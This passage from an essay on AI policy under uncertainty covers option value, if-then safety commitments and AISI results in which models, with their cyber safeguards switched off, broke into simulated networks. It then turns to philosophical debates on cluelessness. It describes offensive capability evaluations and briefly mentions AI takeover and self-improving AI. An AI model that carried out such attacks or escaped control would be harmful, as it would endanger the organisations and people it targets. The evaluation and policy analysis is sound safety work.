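| Programme on a two-year contract | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Evaluation team, then whichever grant is better | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| Programme with a right to cancel, then whichever grant is better | 20 | 29 | 49 |

The second-year figure of 29 is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 15, which assumes the funder chooses with full knowledge. The programme does better in the first year, but a funder who can only get the two-year contract should start with the evaluation team. A right to cancel the programme after a year is worth 9 units, but it would be worth nothing if the funder didn't expect to learn anything in that year.

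Waiting can be irreversible too. The programme's specialists may take other jobs if nobody hires them now. The two-year contract would be better than starting with the evaluation team if a late start cut the programme's second-year benefit against a real threat from 50 units to less than 40. If the programme couldn't start late at all, a funder who began with the evaluation team would get only 30 units.

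Both kinds of irreversibility occur in AI policy. A company can withdraw access to a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't recall the copies. A government that waits for better evidence before restricting such a model may be too late to control its spread.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the timing problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence about its dangers or about which safeguards work. According to Xavier's summary in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), governments that act early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed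 to serious harm.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against waiting for strong evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but think a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. AI companies also control much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what would count against them. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to those the tobacco industry used in the 1960s, and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, to delay regulation. They conclude that the first rules should make evidence easier to get, for instance by requiring companies to document their systems and report incidents.

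Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry more about acting too early. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic restrictions. They especially oppose attempts to limit powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because a society that depends on a few systems is more vulnerable when one fails. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause, through stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

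The two positions overlap a good deal. Both favour incident reporting, which the option-value argument supports because it costs little and is easy to abandon. They disagree mainly about how much time there will be to act once the evidence is clear. Slow adoption of AI by ordinary businesses would leave more time to deal with job losses, but it would help less with cyberattacks, because criminals can use AI to attack a hospital or bank that hasn't adopted it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

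Experts may also take longer to agree than expected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technical change. If so, another year of research may settle last year's questions while new systems raise different ones.

### Agreeing on a response before the signal arrives

A conditional commitment is a middle course between acting on a guess and waiting for proof. People agree now on an observable signal, called a trigger, what they will do if it appears, and who decides whether it has appeared. This can turn a vague belief into a definite plan, even among people who disagree about how likely a threat is.

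Suppose the members of the funder's board have estimates of the threat's probability that range from 10% to 60%. They can't agree on a grant today because the break-even probability is 30%. But they could commission the study described earlier, which is right 80% of the time. A positive result would raise the most sceptical member's estimate from 10% to about 31%, and a negative one would lower the most worried member's estimate from 60% to about 27%. The whole board can therefore agree in advance to fund the programme after a positive result and the evaluation team after a negative one.

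Holden Karnofsky described this approach for AI companies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the weights from theft. If it couldn't do both in time, it would delay the model. A company that doubts such a model will ever exist gives up little by agreeing.

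The leading companies' safety frameworks follow this pattern. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards and named the bodies that make the decisions. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

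While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it expanded its tests of safeguards and security. A company that acts when it can't rule out danger acts at a much lower probability than one that waits for confirmation. Whether that makes sense depends on how the harm of missing a dangerous model compares with the harm of a false alarm. If missing one would be nine times as bad, then under the break-even formula the company should respond to any probability above 10%.

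Mengesha adds that false alarms do lasting harm, because they make the threshold less credible and create pressure to relax it. Companies should therefore disclose both their thresholds and how they will interpret ambiguous results. They have reasons not to, since a vague policy leaves managers freer to react to competitors and bargain with regulators.

Commitments can also weaken as the time to honour them approaches. Anthropic's original policy was to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and drops the promise to pause even if competitors continue. It explained that tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that no company could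 meet the strictest security requirements by itself. It also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of AI development.

The last argument is serious, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the original promise. A commitment that lapses whenever a rival keeps going provides little protection in a race, when people most need it. The unclear test results are a separate problem that any conditional plan will face, including one that a government enforces.

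### Whether the signal comes early enough

A trigger is useful only if it precedes the harm by longer than the response takes. Let L be the time between a dangerous capability first existing and the harm it causes. Let d be the time until the people responsible learn of the capability, and r the time they need to decide on a response and carry it out. The plan can prevent the harm only if

d + r < L.

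For example, suppose a threat would cause harm nine months after the first model capable of it exists. Testing and reporting take two months, and a defensive programme needs another six to hire staff and start work, so it would start one month before the harm. But if the funder's board meets only every three months and hasn't agreed on a response in advance, waiting for the next meeting could bring the total to 11 months.

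Governments are often slower than a funder's board. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

Cybersecurity is an unusually good test of the condition because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published dated results. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far AI models get in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. OpenAI's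 GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in, and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
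|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with no planted weakness |
| Date of result | April 2026 | Published in December 2026 |
| Successful runs | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |
| Earlier model | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's successful runs had a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the cyber range to last much longer.

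Someone who treated the April result as a signal to improve security had at most about seven months before a model could break into a hardened network, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Seven months is enough to install updates, restrict access and keep better logs, as AISI advised at the time, but it may be too short for a large organisation to rebuild old systems. Models also became more capable during those months, so defences designed for April's models might be finished on time and still fail against November's. Defences therefore have to be designed for the capabilities models are expected to have when the work is finished.

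Neither result directly measures harm. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and neither range had active defenders. In the Zero Energy tests, a setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. An attacker would need to get around the safeguards, obtain access illegally or wait for a similar model with public weights. AISI found that models with public weights trailed the leading ones by six to ten months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. If the old gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, a freely available equivalent would arrive between about May and September 2027. AISI cautions that its earlier comparison doesn't predict whether public models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

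The available evidence on real attacks shows that some warnings left time to respond. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months, and software makers then issued security fixes at record rates. Martin had seen no comparable rise in attacks when he wrote in September. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September, about five months after the first result on The Last Ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap public models. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, because basic security would help against these attacks whether or not anyone had forecast them. These attacks don't establish that basic security will be enough against models that can defeat Zero Energy.

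The December result also came too late for outside organisations to use before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, after AISI had tested it but about two weeks before AISI published its findings. OpenAI didn't need the published report, because it had rated the model Critical at launch. On the day AISI published its findings, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described the progress as changing the risks for every organisation.

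A signal is easier to use if it strengthens gradually. On The Last Ones, rising step counts showed that a complete attack was getting closer. On Zero Energy, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol completed no attacks, and the next models tested completed one in every finished run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests at several levels of difficulty. Between the same two OpenAI models, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. A planner could set an early trigger on the hard challenges and keep the top category for a more demanding response. It would also help to build the next test before models beat the current one, since the five months needed to build it are a large part of the time available.

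### Which decisions need a trigger

Some measures are worth taking now because they don't depend on when advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues separate these from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of AI progress and places where countries can coordinate. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that powerful AI is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes that it isn't. Anyone who adopts a strategy from the second group should state what it assumes and when they will reconsider it.

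Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of action to the subject.

| Area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests demonstrate a dangerous capability, before release | A model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing and training of specialists | Continuously | These investments take years to mature, and stopping and starting is expensive |
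| Jobs and retraining | When effects on work, wages or productivity appear | Governments can measure these effects and adjust their response |

The approach in the last row works only if job losses build up over years. Sarma and colleagues accept that AI could automate a wide range of office work so quickly that retraining would not help. Governments would have to prepare even for a gradual change, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. To meet the lead-time condition, they have to complete the slow parts of r before the signal arrives.

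For security, they recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building an evaluation team too early. They also give reasons against taking this reasoning too far. Almost any precaution seems minor compared with a catastrophe, and some of the harm precautions do is hard to see. Nobody can count the research projects that a premature rule discouraged, and compliance costs fall most heavily on small companies. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for an evaluation team, which is useful on any timeline, than for a strict licensing law.

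Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing a strategy, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to remain difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single result. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI reaches it.

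This history is weaker evidence against automatic responses than it appears, because governments had mostly not attached any response to those milestones. Xavier wants public institutions to do so, so that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension take effect automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear. On option-value grounds, an automatic response is reasonable if it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as restricting access to a model for two weeks while experts examine it. For a permanent ban or a large new programme, the trigger should instead start a review with a deadline.

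Frequent monitoring matters under either approach. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. The AISI results made that description out of date before the end of the year. Sarma and colleagues also say that annual assessments will be too slow if powerful AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

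### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Another approach is to allow more time to respond instead of trying to respond faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for American legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

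The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

A fixed wait has a clear advantage over a danger threshold because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins. Someone still has to decide whether the model's capabilities are "significantly greater", and a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements. The wait is also fairly easy to reverse. If the model turns out to be safe, the company has lost two or three months of using it for research, though the delay could matter if a rival without such a rule overtakes it.

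In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
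|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but considers it far too short. The group thinks making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years. The United States is not nearly that far ahead of China, so such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland also prefers limiting the computing power that companies devote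 to AI research to blocking models at certain capability thresholds.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This conditional commitment has no signal, deadline or independent person to judge whether the condition has been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

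Much of this dispute depends on how long the response takes. If the main task is to test a new model, correct its faults and improve monitoring, 60 to 90 days could be enough. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days and published the results less than three weeks later. But 90 days would not have been long enough to build Zero Energy, and it would be far too short if researchers need years to learn how to control systems much more capable than people. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore at least as important as the wait's initial length, and a law would need to specify which findings would justify an extension.

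## What to do when no option is robust

A waiting period or a trigger helps only if people can tell which response would do good. This has been easy in the two-grant example, where the worst a grant could do was achieve nothing, but real projects can backfire. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) repeats some examples from Friederich: research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone make a biological weapon, and cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

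Suppose both grants have side effects that the funder can't foresee. The evaluation team's side effects could be worth anything from −50 to +50 units, on top of its usual 30. The targeted programme still produces 100 units if the threat is real, but could be worth anything from −80 to +20 if it is not.

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real | Expected value at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | −20 to 80 | −20 to 80 | −20 to 80 |
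| Targeted programme | 100 | −80 to 20 | −8 to 52 |
| Neither grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges in the last column contain every expected value that the evidence allows. Neither grant is better than doing nothing throughout its range, so the funder doesn't know whether either would do more good than harm. The funder could be sure about the team's grant only if it could rule out side effects worse than −30. If the funder also doubts the 40% figure and allows for 20 to 60%, the programme's range widens to between −44 and 68.

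### Simple and complex cluelessness

In philosophy, people are clueless when they can't tell which option would have better consequences overall. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes a simple form of this problem from a complex one.

Helping an elderly woman across the road, for example, slightly delays her, you and the people you both pass, and even a few seconds' delay can change which child a couple conceives. That child's whole life is then a consequence of your help. These effects don't fade with time, and they don't fully cancel out. If 10,000 equally large effects are each good or bad at random, their total is typically around 100 times the size of one of them. You can therefore never know that helping turned out for the best.

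Greaves thinks this is harmless, because it doesn't change the expected value of helping. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The two should get equal probabilities, so they cancel in the calculation. If the evaluation team's side effects were like this, the team would still be worth 30 units.

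This answer relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. James Lenman, who raised the cluelessness problem in 2000, rejects the principle. It can produce contradictions, because the chance that a book of unknown colour is red seems to be one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves replies that this refutes only the principle's most general form, and that the principle is safe to use for stories that match in every detail. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

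In complex cases, we have good reasons to expect each option to have better long-run effects, but the reasons differ in kind and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, although parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. A larger population could be good or bad. Foreign funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The arguments that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

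Many everyday choices are complex in the same way, including which job to take, whether to have children and whether a country should go to war. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Greaves concludes that donors may be worrying too much, or that philosophers have not yet found the real source of the worry.

### What each decision rule permits

The main rules for sets of probabilities give different advice when the sign of an option's value is unknown. Maximality, the rule behind Hill's incomplete preferences, is more permissive than Isaac Levi's E-admissibility. The table shows what each rule permits if the funder can make only one whole grant. In the third column, any combination of side effects is possible. In the fourth, the team's value rises steadily from −20 to 80 as the programme's falls from 52 to −8.

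| Rule | An option is permissible if | Unrelated side effects | Opposed side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No other option is better at every probability in the set | All three | All three |
| E-admissibility | It is best, or joint best, at some probability in the set | All three | Either grant |
| Worst-case rule | No other option has a higher lowest expected value | Neither grant | Neither grant |

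When the side effects are opposed, at least one grant is always worth 25 units or more, so doing nothing is never the best option and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality still allows doing nothing, because neither grant is better in every case.

The funder can do better if it can split the money and both benefits and side effects are proportional to spending. Giving 62.5% to the programme and the rest to the team is then worth 25 units at every probability in the set. All three rules now exclude doing nothing, and the worst-case rule selects this split. If the side effects are unrelated, no split helps, because both grants could turn out badly.

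The worst-case rule favours doing nothing partly because the table measures every option against it. If the funder measured against the evaluation team instead, the team would be worth 0, doing nothing −80 to 20, and the programme −88 to 72, so the rule would select the team. Doing nothing also has unknown long-run consequences, so a funder can't assume it is the safe choice.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds faults in each rule. Maximality can permit an option that isn't best at any probability. The worst-case rule requires extreme pessimism, which rationality may allow but surely doesn't demand. E-admissibility conflicts with a common preference for known odds. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single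 probability of black fits both preferences, since the first requires a probability below one third and the second requires one above it. Mogensen claims only that nobody has a clearly better rule than maximality, not that maximality is correct.

### Malaria nets and superhero wishes

Mogensen uses maximality to challenge a view many donors find obvious, that someone who cares equally about everyone and wants to do the most good should give to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children, such as a day as Batman's sidekick, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bed nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that this saved a young child's life for about $4,500.

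But long-run effects may matter far more than the life saved. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, saving one life is worth as much as changing the probability of extinction by one in ten quadrillion. Nobody can tell whether giving out nets raises or lowers that probability by such a small amount. A reasonable set of probabilities would then include some at which the wish does more good, and under maximality the donor doesn't have to prefer either option.

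E-admissibility might still exclude the wish if the donor has more options. For example, if nets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity might do more good than either nets or the wish. If some alternative like this always beats the wish, the wish is never best. Mogensen doubts that we know enough about those alternatives to be sure.

The same problem applies to projects aimed directly at the far future. Mogensen expects that maximality doesn't require donating to reduce the risk of extinction from AI or engineered diseases, because there is so little evidence that the projects work. Mogensen also admits that nobody can prove how wide a rational person's set of probabilities should be, and is still inclined to believe the usual recommendations.

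### Elga's case for precise credences

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must be "sharp", meaning single numbers. Suppose someone tells the funder in advance that they will offer two bets, one after the other. Bet A wins $15 if the threat is not real and loses $10 if it is. Bet B wins $15 if the threat is real and loses $10 if it is not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

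If the threat's probability could be anywhere from 5 to 80%, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $13.75, and bet B between −$8.75 and $10. Maximality permits the funder to refuse each bet when it comes. A funder who refuses both gives up a certain gain of $5, which seems irrational, though it isn't the sure loss that some people call it. Someone with a sharp credence who maximises expected value can't make this mistake, because bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking.

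One answer is that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is permissible. Another is to choose a whole plan, and Kollin and colleagues favour a method for this called wise choice, developed by Wlodek Rabinowicz. It permits a plan only if you would never have a reason to abandon it partway and no other such plan has a better result. At every probability, refusing both bets is worse than taking both, so wise choice rules out refusing both, and a funder who has refused bet A must take bet B.

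Elga finds it odd that refusing bet A should affect the choice about bet B, since bet B adds the same amount either way for someone who values every dollar equally. Kollin and colleagues accept this small departure from purely forward-looking choice because the funder never has to pick an option it considers worse. The worst-case rule also avoids the problem if the funder plans ahead, since taking bet A ensures the funder will later want bet B.

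Elga's argument also doesn't determine which sharp credence to have. A funder with a credence of 10% and a funder with a credence of 75% both avoid missing the $5, but they may fund opposite projects. A foundation can get most of the benefit of a sharp credence by reviewing related grants together. If two grants have opposed side effects, departments reviewing them separately could each reasonably refuse one, although giving each grant half the money would guarantee at least 16 units.

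### Whether a best guess always exists

Greaves describes a sceptic who thinks people should settle on a credence, by whatever means, and then maximise expected value. Greaves allows that this view may be right. A funder who took the middle of each range would value the team at 30 units and the programme at 22, and would fund the team.

This ranking depends on limits that the funder largely made up. If the funder had set the team's worst side effect at −70 instead of −50, the team's midpoint would fall to 20 and the programme would win. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, says the objection to a single number is that it is arbitrary, not that it is hard to produce.

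People who defend best guesses reply that everyone has to choose something. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think one option has better consequences. Defenders of best guesses also argue that intuitions about what does the most good are probably a little better than chance, which would be enough to favor one option. DiGiovanni points out that nobody has tested such intuitions against total consequences. Success at short-term forecasting is weak evidence that the intuitions are reliable, and our bias toward thinking of some possibilities rather than others is evidence that they aren't. It is unclear how to weigh the two.

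Precise credences did well in a simulation by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. Simulated players bet on a coin of unknown bias over 1,000 games, learning from four new tosses before each game. One player started with a single probability distribution that treated every bias as equally likely. The others started with sets of distributions and used nine decision rules. The player with the single distribution earned more on average, and none of the others beat it at any of the five biases tested. It was also better at avoiding net losses, because the cautious players missed profitable bets and so had smaller winnings to offset their losses.

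Radzvilas and colleagues don't think this result is enough reason to give up sets of probabilities. The coin gave quick, reliable feedback, and players with precise probabilities learned from it faster. A funder whose grant may affect people centuries from now gets no such feedback, so the result supports using best guesses about next year's research more than it supports using them about the far future.

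Magnus Vinding proposes a compromise in which a preference can be stronger or weaker. One version measures its strength by dividing the difference between two options' midpoints by half the sum of their ranges' widths. A result of 1 means the ranges only just touch. The team is better than the programme to a degree of only 8 ÷ 80 = 0.1, while the programme is better than doing nothing to a degree of 22 ÷ 30, or about 0.73. This approach avoids a fault in maximality, which lets a single outlying probability turn a clear preference into none. Vinding's essay shared second place in an August 2026 competition for critiques of cluelessness, which Aldred and Tremlett (2026) describe in *Results*. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the edges of such ranges are too fuzzy for even a degree of preference to be clear.

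### Unawareness

The funder has assumed that it can at least put limits on how large the side effects could be. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't do this well, because many relevant futures have never occurred to us. Even the ones we can name, such as "AI takes over", are too broad to value precisely.

The 2026 summary sets out the argument in three premises.

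1. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason for either action.
3. Everyone's understanding of total consequences is that coarse, for any two actions.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

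A natural objection is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, as they do when you help someone across the road. DiGiovanni replies that we have no reason to expect an exact balance, because discovering a new effect should change our beliefs about those we haven't discovered. People who try to do the most good have repeatedly found considerations that reversed a project's apparent value.

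Another objection is that we are unaware of many things in daily life too, yet we still make sensible choices. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement where we understand what produces the results and have a record of success in similar cases. A doctor choosing a common drug meets both conditions, while someone trying to improve the next million years meets neither.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Past surprises show that ranges should be wide, but not that they should always include zero. Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one at which work on AI risk saves only one life per $100,000. They are more confident that this figure would be unreasonable as a single best guess. Kollin and colleagues, who quote them, think even their doubt about the set is too confident, given how easily such work could backfire. Neither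 side has a method for deciding where the range should end.

### Setting aside what you are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which bases a decision only on the consequences you are not clueless about. In their version of the charity example, nets give one child a benefit of 10 and a wish gives another child a benefit of 1. Future people get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with the wish and somewhere between 30% and 80% with the nets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. Under bracketing, you set future people aside and choose the nets, because a benefit of 10 is greater than a benefit of 1.

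There are two ways to decide what to set aside. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately, ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly at least as good as the other in total. It recommends an option if it is at least as good as the other for every such group and better for at least one.

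Suppose the grants' foreseen benefits go to one group and their side effects fall on another. Both versions of bracketing set the second group aside, which leaves the programme worth 40 units and the team worth 30, as in the original example. If the threat's probability could be anywhere from 20 to 60%, bracketing still favours either grant over doing nothing, but it no longer favours one grant over the other.

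The bottom-up version can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. In the next example, also from Kollin and colleagues, nobody knows how likely the event is.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Bob 10, Cat 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0, Cat 10 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Bob 0, Cat 20 | Ann 0, Bob 20, Cat 0 |

Option B produces 20 units either way, and option A produces only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob, and unclear which is better for Cat, so bottom-up bracketing counts only the effect on Ann and chooses A. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because it chooses B.

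The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends the other version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. On this view, moral reasons come from individual people. Only Ann has a clear complaint about either choice, so a better total shouldn't override her complaint. Mogensen objects that the result may depend on how you pick out individuals. If you invent a name for whoever would end up with 20 units under option B, option A is certain to be worse for that person.

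Both versions can also produce circular rankings, because each comparison sets different people aside. In one of Kollin and colleagues' cases, bracketing ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Someone who starts with *a*, and will later have chances to swap it for *b* or *c*, can foresee ending up with *b*. They prefer a slightly worse version of *a* to *b*, so they trade *a* for the worse version at the start, although they could simply have kept *a*. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first use wise choice to remove plans that are clearly worse overall, then apply bracketing. They suspect that this may still give bad advice when someone could gather information that would change whom to set aside.

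Brian Hedden raises the deeper problem that being unable to say which option is better for future people doesn't make the reasons on each side equal, so a small known benefit needn't settle the matter. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a view they reject about how reasons combine. Their main argument for bracketing is that it matches common sense in cases such as the nets.

Bracketing may not even deliver that result in practice. Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the proposal, points out that the nets seem to be good for some far-future people and bad for others. If so, bracketing can't simply leave those people out, and the donor is again clueless about whether the nets do more good than harm.

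### Choosing when guidance runs out

Even under maximality, consequences rule out some options. If a second evaluation team had the same side effects as the first but wasted 5 units, it would be worse at every probability. Elliott Thornley, who won the competition, argues we can exclude many more. Under standard assumptions, an option that is not best at any probability is worse than some random mixture of other options, just as doing nothing was worse than the 62.5% split. Clifton finds the argument interesting but doubts that people can identify such options in practice. Clifton also gives little weight to an option that is best at one probability and terrible at another.

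The funder may simply pick one of the remaining options, as someone might pick between two equally good meals. But a small side dish added to one meal would settle that choice, while adding 1 unit to the team's value would only move its range to −19 to 81, which isn't enough to decide between the options. Greaves notes that people happily pick at random between equally good options, so having to choose arbitrarily can't by itself explain why cluelessness feels so uncomfortable. Greaves thinks the most promising explanation is a rule under which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible, but that rule doesn't help anyone choose.

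Other moral reasons can help. DiGiovanni stresses that the unawareness argument only undermines impartial concern for total consequences, not rules against dishonesty or virtues such as compassion. A funder could keep a promise to an existing grantee, respect its donors' wishes or help people in obvious need. A critic can answer that this relies on a hidden best guess, because anyone who keeps a small promise when the consequences might be enormous seems to have judged that they aren't. The funder can reply that it has made no such judgement, and that its reason to keep the promise isn't cancelled by reasons it can't assess. That reply needs an argument much like the one for bracketing and faces Hedden's objection too.

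Saving the money and learning more may not be robust either, though it looks safer. Suppose a free study would reveal the team's side effects exactly. The funder could then pay for the team only if its total value was positive, so the plan would be worth between 0 and 80 units, never less than doing nothing. If the study cost 5 units, the range would become −5 to 75, and the funder again could not say whether the plan was better than doing nothing. The study might also have side effects of its own, and the money saved might go to something worse. Someone who recommends building capacity in every case is therefore guessing that people will use it well.

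That guess may be reasonable, and a funder who accepts best guesses can make it openly. A funder who rejects best guesses when choosing grants should not rely on one here. DiGiovanni recommends being honest about whether a project was chosen after weighing its consequences or because nobody has suggested anything better. Both reasons may lead to the same grant, but a funder who chose for the second reason is more likely to consider a better proposal when one arrives.

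## Acting on a detailed forecast: the dispute over AI 2027

A funder willing to act on best guesses still has to decide how detailed a guess to rely on. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a useful test because it is extremely detailed and many people used it anyway. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since testified to a Senate subcommittee.

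### What the scenario describes

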